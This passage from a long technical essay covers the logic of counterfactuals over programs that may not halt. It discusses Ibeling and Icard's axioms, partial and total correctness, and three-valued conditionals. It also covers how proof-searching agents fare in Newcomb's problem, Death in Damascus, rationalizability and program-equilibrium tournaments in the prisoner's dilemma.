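| Halting on every input and under every intervention | D | no |
| Deterministic and always halting | F and D | no |

Ibeling and Icard prove that each system is sound and complete for its class, meaning that its theorems are exactly the formulas true of every program in the class. Even the strongest of the four lacks the composition rule that Bea and Cam break. With both F and D, box and diamond are equivalent, and denying "if α, then B" amounts to asserting "if α, then not B". Ibeling and Icard's 2019 paper combines F and D into one axiom, which expresses the assumption that solutions always exist and are unique.

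The completeness proof takes any formula that the axioms can't refute and constructs a program that makes it true. *On the Conditional Logic of Simulation Models* describes the program in detail. It starts by trying to flip each relevant variable. If the value doesn't change, an intervention must be holding it, so the program can work out which intervention it is under. It then runs a block of code written for that intervention:

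- If the formula requires one outcome, the block sets the variables to produce it.
- If the formula requires several possible outcomes, the block chooses between them nondeterministically.
- If the formula requires [α]B for a contradictory B, the block is an infinite loop.

F makes the nondeterministic choice unnecessary, and D makes the loop unnecessary.

The completeness result covers only finite sets of assumptions. Let f be a function from whole numbers to whole numbers that no program computes, with f(n) never equal to n. For every n, assume that if Xₙ were 1, then the variable X with index f(n) would also be 1 and no other variable would. A program can satisfy any finite number of these assumptions by storing the required answers. But no program can satisfy all of them, because we could then compute f by setting Xₙ to 1 and seeing which other variable came out as 1.

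### Which questions an algorithm can answer

An algorithm can decide whether some program makes a given formula of this logic true. Ibeling and Icard prove that this problem is NP-complete for all four classes, so it is as hard as the corresponding problem in propositional logic. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP problem, even if finding one may take very long. Here the proposed solution is a program like those in the completeness proof. Its length grows at most with the cube of the formula's length, and its code shows the effect of each intervention.

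No algorithm can decide in general whether a given program makes ⟨α⟩B true, except in the trivial case where α and B contradict each other. For any program P, we can write a second program that first runs P, using only variables that α and B don't mention, and then, if P halts, makes B true and halts. The second program satisfies ⟨α⟩B exactly when P halts, so an algorithm that could decide the conditional would solve the halting problem. Ibeling and Icard instead prove this using a form of Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide whether programs have a given property of input-output behaviour, unless all programs have it or none do.

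A search through the runs can always confirm a true diamond conditional, by finding a run that halts with B true, or refute a false box conditional, by finding one that halts with B false. But if a diamond is false or a box is true because the program loops, running the program cannot show this. Showing it requires a proof that the program never halts, such as the proof that copy() never returns.

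### Partial and total correctness

The two conditionals resemble two standards for checking software. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Dynamic Logic* traces the notation to the computer scientist Vaughan Pratt, who in 1976 turned Tony Hoare's method for proving programs correct into a logic with a box for each program. The basic statements in Hoare's method have the form "if A is true when the program starts, then B is true when it finishes." Pratt's notation for this is A → [π]B, where π is the program. The formula covers only executions that terminate.

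Computer scientists call this partial correctness. Total correctness also requires that the program terminates. An infinite loop is a partially correct program for sorting, or for any other task, because it never finishes with a wrong answer. Partial correctness is still useful to a programmer who can prove termination separately.

Ibeling and Icard's box counterfactual, [α]B, is a claim of partial correctness about the altered program. If the program is deterministic, their diamond counterfactual, ⟨α⟩B, is a claim of total correctness. If it is nondeterministic, even box and diamond together don't express total correctness. For example, if the altered program can either halt with B true or loop forever, [α]B and ⟨α⟩B are both true, but the program might never halt. Friedrichsdorf (1998) notes in *Dynamic logics* that dynamic logics can express the stronger claim that every execution terminates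 in a state with a given property.

Equations don't have this difficulty, because a solution either exists or doesn't. *Axiomatizing Causal Reasoning* (2014), a later posting of Halpern's paper, combines diamond and box to express that the altered equations have a solution and that all their solutions give a variable the same value.

For programs that toss coins, Ibeling defines the probability of a conditional as the probability that the tosses make it true. Suppose the altered program has a 50% chance of halting with B true, a 20% chance of halting with B false and a 30% chance of never halting. Then the diamond conditional ⟨α⟩B has a probability of 50% and the box conditional [α]B has a probability of 80%. The difference between the two always equals the probability that the altered program never halts.

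This difference can be zero even if the program has a run that never ends. Ibeling's example program draws random bits until it draws a 1, so it runs forever only if every bit is 0, which has probability 0. Ibeling shows that if a program halts with probability 1 under every intervention, then the laws for always-halting programs, including D, hold with probability 1. Icard argues against studying only such programs, because a tiny change to one can introduce a positive probability of running forever, as in the race between the tortoise and the hare.

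### Conditionals without a truth value

A third option is that the conditional is neither true nor false when the altered program never halts. We can treat the conditional as a program that runs the altered program, checks B at the end and returns 1 for true or 0 for false. If the altered program never halts, neither does this one, so the conditional's value is ⊥.

Kleene's strong three-valued tables, which Kripke used for sentences about truth, then give values to compound claims. The negation of ⊥ is ⊥. When at least one part is ⊥, "and" and "or" work as follows:

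| P | Q | P and Q | P or Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ⊥ | ⊥ | 1 |
| 0 | ⊥ | 0 | ⊥ |
| ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ |

The order of P and Q doesn't matter.

This third reading, the three-valued conditional, is monotone in the information order, but the box [α]B and the diamond ⟨α⟩B are not. Replacing an output of ⊥ with an ordinary output changes [α]B from true to false if the new output makes B false, and changes ⟨α⟩B from false to true if it makes B true. So no program can compute either of them from the altered program's output. The three-valued conditional has no truth value until the altered program produces an output.

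The drawback is that some laws of ordinary logic no longer hold. If a conditional C has the value ⊥, then so does "C or not C", which is a theorem in all four of Ibeling and Icard's systems. The three-valued language also can't express that the altered program never halts. Kleene's tables give ⊥ to every compound whose parts are all ⊥, so no combination of conditionals about the looping program is ever true. In the 2018 logic, we can express that the program never halts by putting a contradiction after the box.

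Another drawback of assigning ⊥ to every claim about a program that never halts is that some of the program's variables can still have definite values. For example, if we set the act of the agent that follows the prediction to two-boxing while the predictor still runs its original code, the program never returns a payoff, but the agent's act is two-boxing because we set it. The claim that the agent takes both boxes would still be ⊥.

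A commenter on the forum post *Getting Unstuck on Counterfactuals* proposes a more fine-grained approach that treats counterfactual worlds as points in an ordered space, possibly a domain. These worlds can differ in how far their facts are determined, as well as in what the facts are. The proposed order puts one world below another if every property that observation could confirm in the first also holds in the second, which in a domain is the information order.

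The comment doesn't explain how to evaluate a conditional in such a world. One way is to find the least fixed point of the altered equations and then apply Kleene's tables to each claim. In the example, the act is 2, while the prediction, the contents of the opaque box and the payoff are all ⊥. "The agent takes both boxes" is true, "the opaque box is full" has no truth value, and "the agent takes both boxes or the opaque box is full" is true. This method restores a principle that fails under diamond: if A were the case, A would be the case. The partial world lies below two complete worlds, one where the prediction is 1 and one where it is 2, and whatever is true in the partial world is true in both.

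The 2019 paper by Ibeling and Icard also distinguishes running forever from leaving facts undetermined. The program they construct from a set of equations never stops because it has infinitely many variables to write, but it writes each one after finitely many steps, so none stays undefined.

### An agent that looks for the best provable payoff

The agent in the 2010 forum post searches for proofs about what each action implies. Consider a similar agent that uses counterfactuals. For each action it looks for amounts u such that it can prove "if I took this action, the payoff would be u", and then it takes the action with the highest amount it has proved. Suppose it considers amounts up to $1,000,000 and faces this world:

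```
world():
    if agent() == 1: return 100
    while true: continue
```

If we fix the agent's output at 1, the program returns $100. If we fix it at 2, the program loops forever.

Under box, the agent chooses the loop. It can easily prove that the loop has no exit, so there are no halting runs after action 2, and the claim that every such run pays $1,000,000 is vacuously true. The same argument proves that action 2 pays $0 and every other amount, but the agent only looks for the highest, so it takes action 2 and never receives anything.

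An agent that is better at proving things can do worse here. No reliable proof system can identify every program that loops, since otherwise we could solve the halting problem by running a program while searching for a proof that it loops. If the loop were too complicated for the agent to detect, the agent would find no payoff for action 2 and take the $100.

The forum post *Decision theory* quotes a well-known example of the same fault. A piece of butter was eaten yesterday and had never been heated. If we read "if it had been heated, it would have melted" as the "if ... then" of propositional logic, it is true because the butter was never heated. But "if it had been heated, it would not have melted" is true for the same reason. To compare its actions, an agent needs counterfactuals that give such statements different truth values.

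In dynamic logic, the ordinary "if ... then" is a kind of box conditional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a small program, written A?, continues if A is true and fails otherwise, and that [A?]B is equivalent to A → B. If butter wasn't heated, the test for heating fails, so there is no successful run in which to check whether it melted. An intervention normally avoids this problem by making A true instead of checking whether it already is. But if the altered program loops, there is again no completed run to check.

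The agent could protect itself by rejecting any action for which it can prove two different payoffs. A deterministic program that halts can't return both, so the two proofs together show that the altered program never halts. The agent could also accept a payoff only after proving that the altered program halts, which for deterministic programs amounts to using diamond.

**Under diamond, the agent takes the $100.** No amount u satisfies the conditional for action 2, so a reliable prover finds no payoff for it. If an action leads to a payoff, the agent can always find a proof of that, because a complete record of the run is a proof. But the agent can't wait to find a payoff for every action, because the search for action 2 would never end. It has to limit its search or prove that action 2 loops.

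Under diamond, "action 2 would pay less than $100" and "action 2 would pay at least $100" are both false, so diamond doesn't imply that action 2 is worse than $100. The agent avoids the loop only because its rule ignores actions without a proved payoff, and a differently worded rule can have the opposite effect. Suppose a cautious agent rejects any action that would cost more than $50. Under diamond it is false that the looping action would cost more than $50, so the agent doesn't reject it. If the agent instead accepts only actions that would cost at most $50, it rejects the loop, because it is also false that the loop would cost at most $50. The two rules agree about every action whose program halts. Under box both claims about the loop are true, so the first rule rejects it and the second accepts it.

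Action 2 leads to an infinite loop, so its payoff is ⊥, and "action 2 pays less than $100" and "action 2 pays at least $100" both have the value ⊥. An agent that takes the highest payoff it can prove will still take the $100, because it finds no payoff for action 2. But an agent that must prove its choice is at least as good as the alternative can't justify either action. If it tries to compare them by running world() with its output fixed at 2, it will never finish deliberating. Ranking the two actions requires assigning a worth to running forever, which a rule for assigning truth values doesn't do.

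## What does an agent choose when the prediction of its choice is undefined?

The agents so far have followed the prediction or defied it by a fixed rule. An agent that wants the highest payoff would run the predictor, work out what the predictor has done as a result, and take whichever action pays most:

```
agent():
    p = predictor()
    return best_action(p)
```

Here best_action(p) searches a finite table of payoffs and returns the action that has the highest payoff if the prediction is p. Game theorists call this action the best response to p, and we write it as f(p). As before, p is the agent's own output, so the choice x must satisfy x = f(x), but now the payoffs determine f.

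Philosophers call the classical solutions of this equation self-ratifying actions. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) takes the idea of self-ratification from the philosophers James Joyce and Allan Gibbard. An action self-ratifies if it still has the best expected consequences after the agent takes into account the evidence that taking it provides. If the predictor is always right, taking x is conclusive evidence that the prediction was x, so x self-ratifies exactly when x = f(x).

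### Four games

In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one, whatever the predictor predicted. So f(1) = f(2) = 2, where 1 means taking one box and 2 means taking both.

The second game is a prisoner's dilemma between two identical deterministic agents. In Soares and Fallenstein's version, each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. The other agent takes the predictor's place, so each agent runs the other. If the other agent cooperates with probability q, cooperating yields 2q on average and defecting yields 2q + 1, so defecting is the best response to either move.

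In the third game, the predictor puts $100 in whichever of two closed boxes it expects the agent to open. The agent may open only one. The best response to a prediction is to fulfil it, so f(1) = 1 and f(2) = 2.

The fourth game rewards evading the prediction. Its standard form is Death in Damascus, which Gibbard and Harper (1978) brought into decision theory in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and tells the man he will come for him tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day and explains that he was surprised because their appointment had always been in Aleppo. Armendt (2019) notes in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* that Somerset Maugham told a version in 1933 and that others go back to at least the ninth century.

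Gibbard and Harper add that Death works from an appointment book, compiled weeks ahead from highly reliable predictions. A person dies if and only if the book names the city where that person will be. In the version by Yudkowsky and Soares, the prediction is certain to be right and fleeing costs $1,000. If the man values his life at more than $1,000, his best response to a prediction of either Damascus or Aleppo is to be in the other city.

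The program above runs the predictor before it reads the table, so f is strict, meaning that f(⊥) = ⊥. The least fixed point of f is therefore ⊥ in all four games. This seems needlessly bad in Newcomb's problem, because the program waits for a prediction that would not change its choice.

How much better could a program do? By the earlier lemma, a program that depends only on its own output is either constant or undefined, so it can answer only if the best action is the same for every prediction. The most generous extension that monotonicity allows answers at once in that case and otherwise gives ⊥. To compute it, the program checks the table first:

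```
agent():
    if best_action(1) == best_action(2): return best_action(1)
    return best_action(predictor())
```

| Game | Classical solutions | Least fixed point, strict | Least fixed point, generous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | two-box | ⊥ | two-box |
| Prisoner's dilemma against a copy | defect | ⊥ | defect |
| Matching the prediction | box 1 and box 2 | ⊥ | ⊥ |
| Death in Damascus | none | ⊥ | ⊥ |

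The generous agent therefore gets an ordinary value exactly when one action is dominant, meaning that it is best whatever the prediction is. This holds for any finite number of actions. In Newcomb's problem the agent returns 2 and the predictor runs it and gets 2, so the opaque box is empty and the agent leaves with $1,000. In the prisoner's dilemma both copies defect and get 1 each.

This assumes that best responses are unique. If the transparent box in Newcomb's problem were empty, one-boxing and two-boxing would pay the same as each other under either prediction, so the agent's choice would depend on how best_action breaks ties. The agent would get $1,000,000 if it broke them in favour of one box and nothing if it broke them in favour of two.

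The last two games have the same least fixed point, but the loop costs the agent more in the matching game, where choosing either box would have paid $100.

An agent that takes any unique classical solution can choose badly, although this rule would let the strict agent two-box as well. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes an example due to Brian Skyrms. With amounts filled in for illustration, the predictor puts $1 in the box it expects the agent to open and $10 in the other. The agent may also open neither box and get 1 cent, and if the predictor expects this, it leaves both boxes empty. If the predictor expects the agent to open one box, the best response is to open the other, but if it expects the agent to open neither, the best response is to open neither. Opening neither box is therefore the only classical solution, although an agent expected to open a box would get at least a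 dollar by opening either one. Manna and Shamir's optimal fixed point selects it too, because the only other solution is ⊥, which doesn't conflict with it. The least fixed point is ⊥, so an agent that uses it never answers and doesn't get the cent.

### Starting from a guess

People who think about these problems rarely loop forever, partly because they begin with some belief about what they will do. Armendt's *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) follows the man in Damascus through his deliberation. If he thinks the book probably names Damascus, Aleppo looks better. Once he notices that he is about to go to Aleppo, he has evidence that the book names Aleppo, and Damascus looks better. Armendt therefore classifies the problem as one of decision instability. In terms of f, the man is applying it repeatedly to an ordinary value, and the result alternates between Damascus and Aleppo without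 end.

Armendt points out that the swings can die down if the man adjusts his beliefs by less each time. He then ends up thinking each city equally likely, so neither action looks better and he picks one. A travel cost slightly changes the probability at which the two actions are equally good. Suppose he values his life at $1,000,000 and fleeing costs $1,000. If d is the probability that Death is in Damascus, staying is worth 1,000,000(1 − d) and fleeing is worth 1,000,000d − 1,000. These are equal when d = 0.5005.

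In Newcomb's problem, the same kind of deliberation leads directly to two-boxing, as Armendt notes, because growing confidence in two-boxing never makes one-boxing look better. In the matching game, it would strengthen whichever guess the agent began with. So a deliberator with a first guess can settle the matching game, unlike the generous program, but the result depends on that guess, which the payoffs don't determine.

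The instability can arise without a predictor. In an example by the philosopher Andy Egan, Mary is deciding whether to shoot her rival. Hitting him is worth 10 to her, missing −10 and not shooting 0. Most people who shoot have a brain lesion that spoils their aim. While Mary expects not to shoot, she thinks she probably lacks the lesion, so shooting looks better, but deciding to shoot is evidence that she has it, which makes refraining look better. Egan concludes that causal decision theory wrongly recommends shooting. Armendt replies that this recommendation rested on her earlier beliefs, and that the theory recommends refraining once she updates them.

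Yudkowsky and Soares are more critical of this reasoning in Death in Damascus. They say the agent treats Death as able to predict everything it does except its final decision. Schwarz objects to theories that approve only self-ratifying actions. He wants decision theory to provide instructions for building an ideal agent, and such instructions "should not fall silent whenever there is no ratifiable option". A program whose value is ⊥ likewise gives no instruction. The post *Dicing with death* describes Skyrms's alternative, in which the agent compares the expected utility of each option with that of its present state of indecision. This requires indecision to have an expected utility, and nothing so far assigns one to ⊥.

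### Machine players

Game theorists ran into the problem when they tried to model perfectly rational players as computers. In *Modeling Rational Players* (1987, with a second part in 1988), Binmore imagined two machines exchanging complete descriptions of themselves before the game begins. Fallenstein and colleagues quote a passage in which Binmore grants that a universal Turing machine can predict an opponent whose design it knows, but says it can't do so perfectly "and simultaneously participate in the action of the game". Binmore took this to be the sense in which perfect rationality is unattainable.

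By 1990 economists had proved the more general result that no Turing machine always plays the correct strategy given its opponent's choice.

1. Take a game in which no action of the first player is dominant. For every action a, there is then some opposing action d(a) against which a is not best.
2. Suppose a machine M reads its opponent's code, always returns an action, and always chooses a best response to what the opponent does.
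3. Build an opponent N that holds its own code, runs M on that code, waits for M's action a, and plays d(a).
4. M returns an action against N by assumption, so N also returns one. But N has chosen it so that M's action is not best, which contradicts step 2.

If the game has a dominant action, M can play it without reading anything. A game is therefore possible exactly when the result for the generous agent is an ordinary value rather than ⊥.

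A machine that simulates its opponent and then best-responds avoids the contradiction because it isn't guaranteed to return an action. It correctly predicts every opponent that does return one. But when it plays N, each simulates the other, so neither ever returns an action.

Canning (1992), in *Rationality, Computability, and Nash Equilibrium*, showed that when both players' algorithms are common knowledge, a player can act rationally if we restrict the games to a natural subset of solvable games and the opponents to those whose algorithms are also rational. The result is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of actions that are best responses to each other. If f gives one player's best responses and g gives the other's, an equilibrium is a classical solution of x = f(y) and y = g(x).

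Some games have no such solution. In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the choices match and the second wins if they differ, so f copies its input and g negates its input. Substituting one equation into the other gives the liar's equation. Fallenstein and colleagues add that a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines which ordinary programs halt, wouldn't solve the problem, because a machine with one can't in general predict another machine with one.

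The difficulty also affects players who learn about each other over a long game, because each player's strategy depends on beliefs about the others' strategies. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) explains why consistent initial beliefs are hard to find. The players need a class of strategies that contains the best strategy for someone who believes the others' strategies come from that same class. Any Nash equilibrium trivially supplies such a class, with one strategy for each player, but it leaves the players nothing to learn. Oracles that answer some questions at random make richer classes possible.

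### Narrowing down the possible actions

A flat domain has nothing between knowing the action and knowing nothing about it. We can add intermediate values by letting the unknown be the set of actions that the agent might still take. The full set, "anything", takes the place of ⊥, and a smaller set carries more information. For a set S of predictions, let

F(S) = {f(p) : p is in S}

so that F(S) contains the best responses to the predictions that remain possible. F is monotone, because removing predictions from S can only remove actions from F(S). Kleene's method then tells us to start with the full set and apply F until nothing changes.

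In the four games, narrowing gives the same answers as the generous agent. It leaves only two-boxing in Newcomb's problem and only defection in the prisoner's dilemma, and it keeps both actions in the other two games. In games with three actions, however, narrowing can leave a single action even when no action is dominant.

Suppose two shops sell the same product to ten customers, at no cost to themselves, and each must charge $2, $3 or $4. Everyone buys from the cheaper shop. If the prices are equal, each shop gets five customers. One shop's earnings are:

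| Own price | Rival charges $2 | Rival charges $3 | Rival charges $4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $10 | $20 | $20 |
| $3 | $0 | $15 | $30 |
| $4 | $0 | $0 | $20 |

The best response to $4 is $3, and the best response to $3 or $2 is $2. If each shop's program runs the other's before it sets a price, both loop. The generous check doesn't help, since the best price isn't the same against every rival price. Narrowing the sets does:

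| Round | Prices still possible for shop 1 | Prices still possible for shop 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | $2, $3, $4 | $2, $3, $4 |
| 1 | $2, $3 | $2, $3 |
| 2 | $2 | $2 |

The first round removes $4, which is never a best response. The price of $3 was best only against $4, so the second round removes it. Both shops charge $2 and earn $10 each, though they would earn $20 each if both charged $4.

After n rounds, the remaining actions are those that f can produce when applied n times. In the shop game f is not constant, but f(f(p)) = $2 for every p. The program can work this out from the payoff table without running its rival. The loop stops even if only one shop's program does this, because the other can then run it, get $2, and return $2 in reply.

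The extra power comes from an assumption about the other player. A shop can rule out charging $4 by looking only at its own earnings. To rule out $3, it must also assume that its rival won't charge $4, which holds if the rival best-responds too. An agent facing a predictor that runs the agent's code doesn't need this kind of assumption, because the predictor won't predict any action that the agent won't take.

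Game theorists call the strategies that survive this process rationalizable. Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce introduced the idea in 1984 to capture what players can infer when they have common knowledge of each other's rationality. In *The Many Faces of Rationalizability*, Apt treats the process as applying a function repeatedly, starting from the whole game. If the function is monotone, a theorem of Alfred Tarski guarantees that the process ends at the function's largest fixed point. This fixed point is the largest because Apt orders sets by inclusion, but it is the least in the information order, which puts the full set at the bottom.

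Monotonicity also makes the order of elimination irrelevant. Suppose we remove $4 from shop 1's list first and leave shop 2's alone. Shop 2 now expects a price of $2 or $3, so its list shrinks to $2 alone. Shop 1's list does the same in the next round, giving the same result as before. Apt proves that this holds for every monotone function of this kind, provided we continue until nothing more can be removed.

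Bernheim's and Pearce's definitions can give different results in infinite games. In one of Apt's examples, two firms may charge any price above 0 and up to 100, and the cheaper firm sells 100 − p units at its price p. Against a rival who charges more than 50, the best price is 50. Against a rival who charges 50 or less, there is no best price, because a slightly smaller undercut always earns more. After one round, only 50 is left for each firm. Under Bernheim's definition, 50 must then do at least as well as every price in the original game. It doesn't, because 49 earns more against a rival at 50, so the next round removes 50 and leaves nothing. Under Pearce's definition, 50 only has to do as well as the prices that remain, so it stays.

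Only Bernheim's version is monotone. Under Pearce's, the outcome can depend on the order in which strategies are removed. For example, if the first round removes only the prices above 50, the next round removes all the rest. *The Role of Monotonicity in the Epistemic Analysis of Strategic Games* (2010) has each player judge strategies against the full initial set at every stage, as Bernheim's version does.

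The empty set is at the top of the information order, where Scott and Strachey put their "overdefined" value. It means the requirements have ruled out every action. This can't happen in a finite game, because every prediction has a best response. Apt also gives an infinite game in which infinitely many rounds leave each of the two players with one strategy, and a further round removes both strategies. The process therefore has to continue past its first infinite run of stages, as Kripke's construction does.

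So far, each player's belief has been a single prediction. Apt also allows beliefs that assign probabilities, which can save actions from elimination. Suppose an agent wins 10 for matching a prediction of left or right and nothing for missing, but can choose a safe 6 instead. The safe action is never best when the agent knows the prediction, but it is best when each prediction has a 50% chance, because guessing then earns only 5 on average. Probabilities make no difference in the shop game, because $4 never earns the most on average, and neither does $3 once $4 has been eliminated.

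### Where to cut the program

None of these ways of handling ⊥ leads to one-boxing. The strict agent never answers, the generous one takes both boxes, and narrowing leaves two-boxing as the only possible action. A cleverer rule for choosing among solutions of x = f(x) couldn't help either, because f(1) = 2, so one-boxing isn't a solution.

To get one-boxing, we have to change the equation, which means cutting the program somewhere else. If we replace the agent's output at every call site, none of its code runs and ⊥ never arises. We can then compare the payoffs directly:

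| Game | Payoffs when we replace every call | Choice | Generous best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | one box $1,000,000, both boxes $1,000 | one-box | two-box |
| Prisoner's dilemma against a copy | cooperate 2, defect 1 | cooperate | defect |
| Matching the prediction | $100 for either box | either | ⊥ |
| Death in Damascus | stay and die, or flee, die and lose $1,000 | stay | ⊥ |

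The treatment of ⊥ decides whether a best-responding agent answers at all. The place of the cut decides which answer Newcomb's problem gets.

The two methods compare different outcomes in the payoff table. A best-responding agent holds the prediction fixed, so each of its comparisons includes an outcome that no agent can get when the predictor runs the agent's code correctly. An agent that replaces every call compares $1,000,000 with $1,000, each of which some agent could get.

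The same choice arises in how we divide up the possible states of the world. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008) discusses whether the columns of the payoff table should be the two predictions or "predictor is correct" and "predictor is mistaken". With the second pair, no action dominates. If the predictor is correct, one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000. If it is mistaken, one-boxing pays nothing and two-boxing $1,001,000. A predictor that runs the agent's code is always correct. An agent that holds this correctness fixed is in effect replacing both calls together, and it takes one box.

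"Fixed point" can mean that an agent's decision and its prediction agree, or that the decision is also the best response to the prediction. The forum post *On decision-prediction fixed points* suggests that an agent able to predict itself will find many points where its decision and prediction agree, and should choose the most effective one. Newcomb's problem has two fixed points of the first kind, the better being one-boxing, but only two-boxing is a fixed point of the second kind. The suggestion therefore helps a best-responding agent only in games with several fixed points of the second kind. If the matching game paid $100 for box 1 and $10 for box 2, both choices would be fixed points of both kinds, and the agent would take the $100.

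A causal decision theorist will say that replacing both calls changes the subject. The box is already full or empty, and the agent wants to know what its act would bring about now. Gibbard and Harper make this precise with a formula that Dorst, in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, sets out:

U(A) = Σᵢ prob(A □→ Sᵢ) D(Sᵢ)

Here A □→ Sᵢ means "if I did A, Sᵢ would be the case", and D(Sᵢ) is how desirable Sᵢ is. The act does not influence the opaque box, so the probability that the box would be full is q for both acts. One-boxing is then worth 1,000,000q and two-boxing 1,000,000q + 1,000.

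The difference between the two acts' payoffs is $1,000 whatever q is, so a causal theorist can recommend two-boxing even when the prediction is ⊥. An agent that calculates q before comparing the acts is strict and never finishes. The generous agent subtracts first when it checks the table, so q cancels. In the matching game and in Death in Damascus, q doesn't cancel.

Yudkowsky and Soares object that the reasoning makes no sense with a perfect predictor. They imagine Carl, a causal decision theorist who takes both boxes. When Carl is asked what would have happened if he had taken one, he describes a world in which the perfect predictor was wrong. The causal theorist can answer that Carl is describing what his act would cause, and that he needn't think such a world will ever occur. Replacing every call also involves a world that can't occur, because the agent's code returns something there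 that it doesn't actually return. But some other agent could have produced the outcome that Yudkowsky and Soares imagine, while no agent could produce the one Carl describes.

The two sides disagree less about which program someone should write before the predictor reads it. Writing "return 1" causes the prediction to be 1, so a causal theorist should also want to install a one-boxing agent. By contrast, Soares and Fallenstein note that in the prisoner's dilemma, if we can reprogram one agent after someone has copied it but before it acts, we should make it defect, as causal decision theory recommends. The two sides still disagree about whether an agent that is already running, with the box already filled, has reason to take only one box.

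## What follows if non-termination is treated as an outcome of its own?

An agent cannot compare two actions by their payoffs if either action leads to an endless loop, because ⊥ is not an amount of money. One solution is to assign a payoff to looping. Anyone who runs a game between programs needs some such rule, since sooner or later a player will submit a program that doesn't finish.

### Payoffs for programs that never return

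In a program equilibrium, two players each submit a program that can read the other program's source code, and neither player could do better by submitting a different one. The examples here use the prisoner's dilemma with Axelrod's payoffs.

Moshe Tennenholtz, who introduced the term "program equilibrium" in 2004, allowed only loop-free programs, which always finish because they can't repeat a step. This rule allows the program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, because a single built-in step can compare two texts, but it excludes the copier, which needs a loop to run another program.

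Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, use a looser rule. They require a "mutually halting" set of programs, in which every program returns a move against every member of the set, including itself. The copier halts against a program that always cooperates and against one that always defects, but any set containing the copier fails because two copiers loop. The paper concentrates on programs that search for a proof of what the opponent will do, up to a fixed proof length, so the search always ends.

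*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* lets programs loop but leaves their payoffs undefined. It counts a program as a best response if it scores highest among the programs that halt against the opponent's. Taken alone, this definition has a loophole. Suppose player 1 submits this program:

```
bully(other):
    if other == "return cooperate": return defect
    while true: continue
```

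If player 2 submits "return cooperate", player 1 gets 5 and player 2 gets 0. Any other program leads to a loop, so it has no payoff and is excluded from the comparison. "Return cooperate" is the only program left, so it is player 2's best response. The two programs form an equilibrium, although player 2 could be sure of at least 1 by defecting against any program that always halts. When the paper later considers more general programs, it restricts them so that none can fail to halt for strategic reasons.

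### Looping as a threat

Giving loops a definite payoff doesn't necessarily remove the threat. Suppose any loop pays both players 0, whoever caused it:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects | Other loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 each | 0 for you, 5 for the other | 0 each |
| You defect | 5 for you, 0 for the other | 1 each | 0 each |
| You loop | 0 each | 0 each | 0 each |

In the ordinary game, a player can guarantee a payoff of at least 1 by defecting, but here the other player can always limit the first player's payoff to 0 by looping.

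Player 1 can use this to take more than an ordinary game allows. Suppose player 2's program tosses a fair coin to choose between cooperating and defecting, and player 1's program defects if it reads exactly that program's text and loops otherwise. Player 1 gets 5 half the time and 1 half the time, an average of 3. Player 2 gets 0 or 1, an average of 0.5. Switching to any other program would make player 1's program loop, leaving player 2 with 0. Player 1 can't improve either, since defecting is the best reply to a coin toss. So the two programs form an equilibrium, even though player 2 gets only half of the 1 it would get from mutual defection.

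Player 1 would lose 3 from the loop and player 2 only 0.5. In a game between people, player 2 might therefore ignore the threat, expecting player 1 to back down. But player 1 has already submitted the program and can't stop it when it starts to loop.

We can work out how far such threats reach from a theorem that Tennenholtz proved. A pair of average payoffs can occur in an equilibrium if two conditions hold, and only then. Some pair of independently randomising players must be able to produce it, and it must give each player at least the lowest payoff to which the other could hold them. In the ordinary game this floor is 1. If every loop pays L to both players, the floor is exactly L, because a player can secure L by looping and the other player can impose L by looping. The choice of L then decides what programs can enforce:

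- If L = 0, the floor excludes nothing, because no payoff in the table is below 0. Players can enforce every outcome, including 5 for one and 0 for the other.
- If L = 1, the floor is the same as in the game without loops.
- If L = 2, mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium, because either player would rather loop.

An organiser can avoid the threat by scoring the two players differently. An open tournament in 2013 gave each program ten seconds to return a move and counted failure to do so as a third result. The program that failed scored as if it had cooperated, and its opponent scored as if it had met a defector. Under this rule, looping always scores less than defecting, and a program that defects still scores 1 when its opponent loops. The organiser wanted to ensure that no player gained by failing to finish or by causing another program to fail to finish.

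The rule achieved this for points but not for rank. One entrant submitted a program that usually waited nine seconds before defecting. An opponent that simulated it twice ran out of time and scored 0 instead of 1. The delay earned the entrant no extra points, but it lowered rivals' scores. In a hundred reruns with the same programs, this entry had the highest average score. The official results had favoured simpler programs. Glass (2026) notes in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* that the top three finishers ignored their opponents' code and played at random.

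Manifold, a website for betting on future events, has hosted similar tournaments. Filan took part in one that disqualified programs for running too long. The rules of another, in *Who will win the second installment of the Manifold iterated prisoner's dilemma tournament?*, give 0 points to a program that doesn't return a result within a second and 3 points to an opponent that does, whatever its move. Looping is useless as a threat under this rule because it helps the opponent. But with the payoffs used here, a player who expects mutual defection would gain 2 points by making the other program crash. The tournament isolated the programs from each other and otherwise let them do anything, with one exception. A program could start hundreds of endlessly looping processes that kept running after the organiser's software stopped the program.

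The following table applies each rule to the same dilemma:

| Rule | Payoff for looping against a defector | Payoff for the defector | Payoff each player can guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only programs that halt | – | – | 1 |
| Any loop pays both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2013 tournament | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Manifold tournament | 0 | 3 | 1 |

A player can guarantee a payoff of 1 by submitting "return defect". A program that runs its opponent first has no such guarantee, because it may never reach its own move.

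### Charging for time

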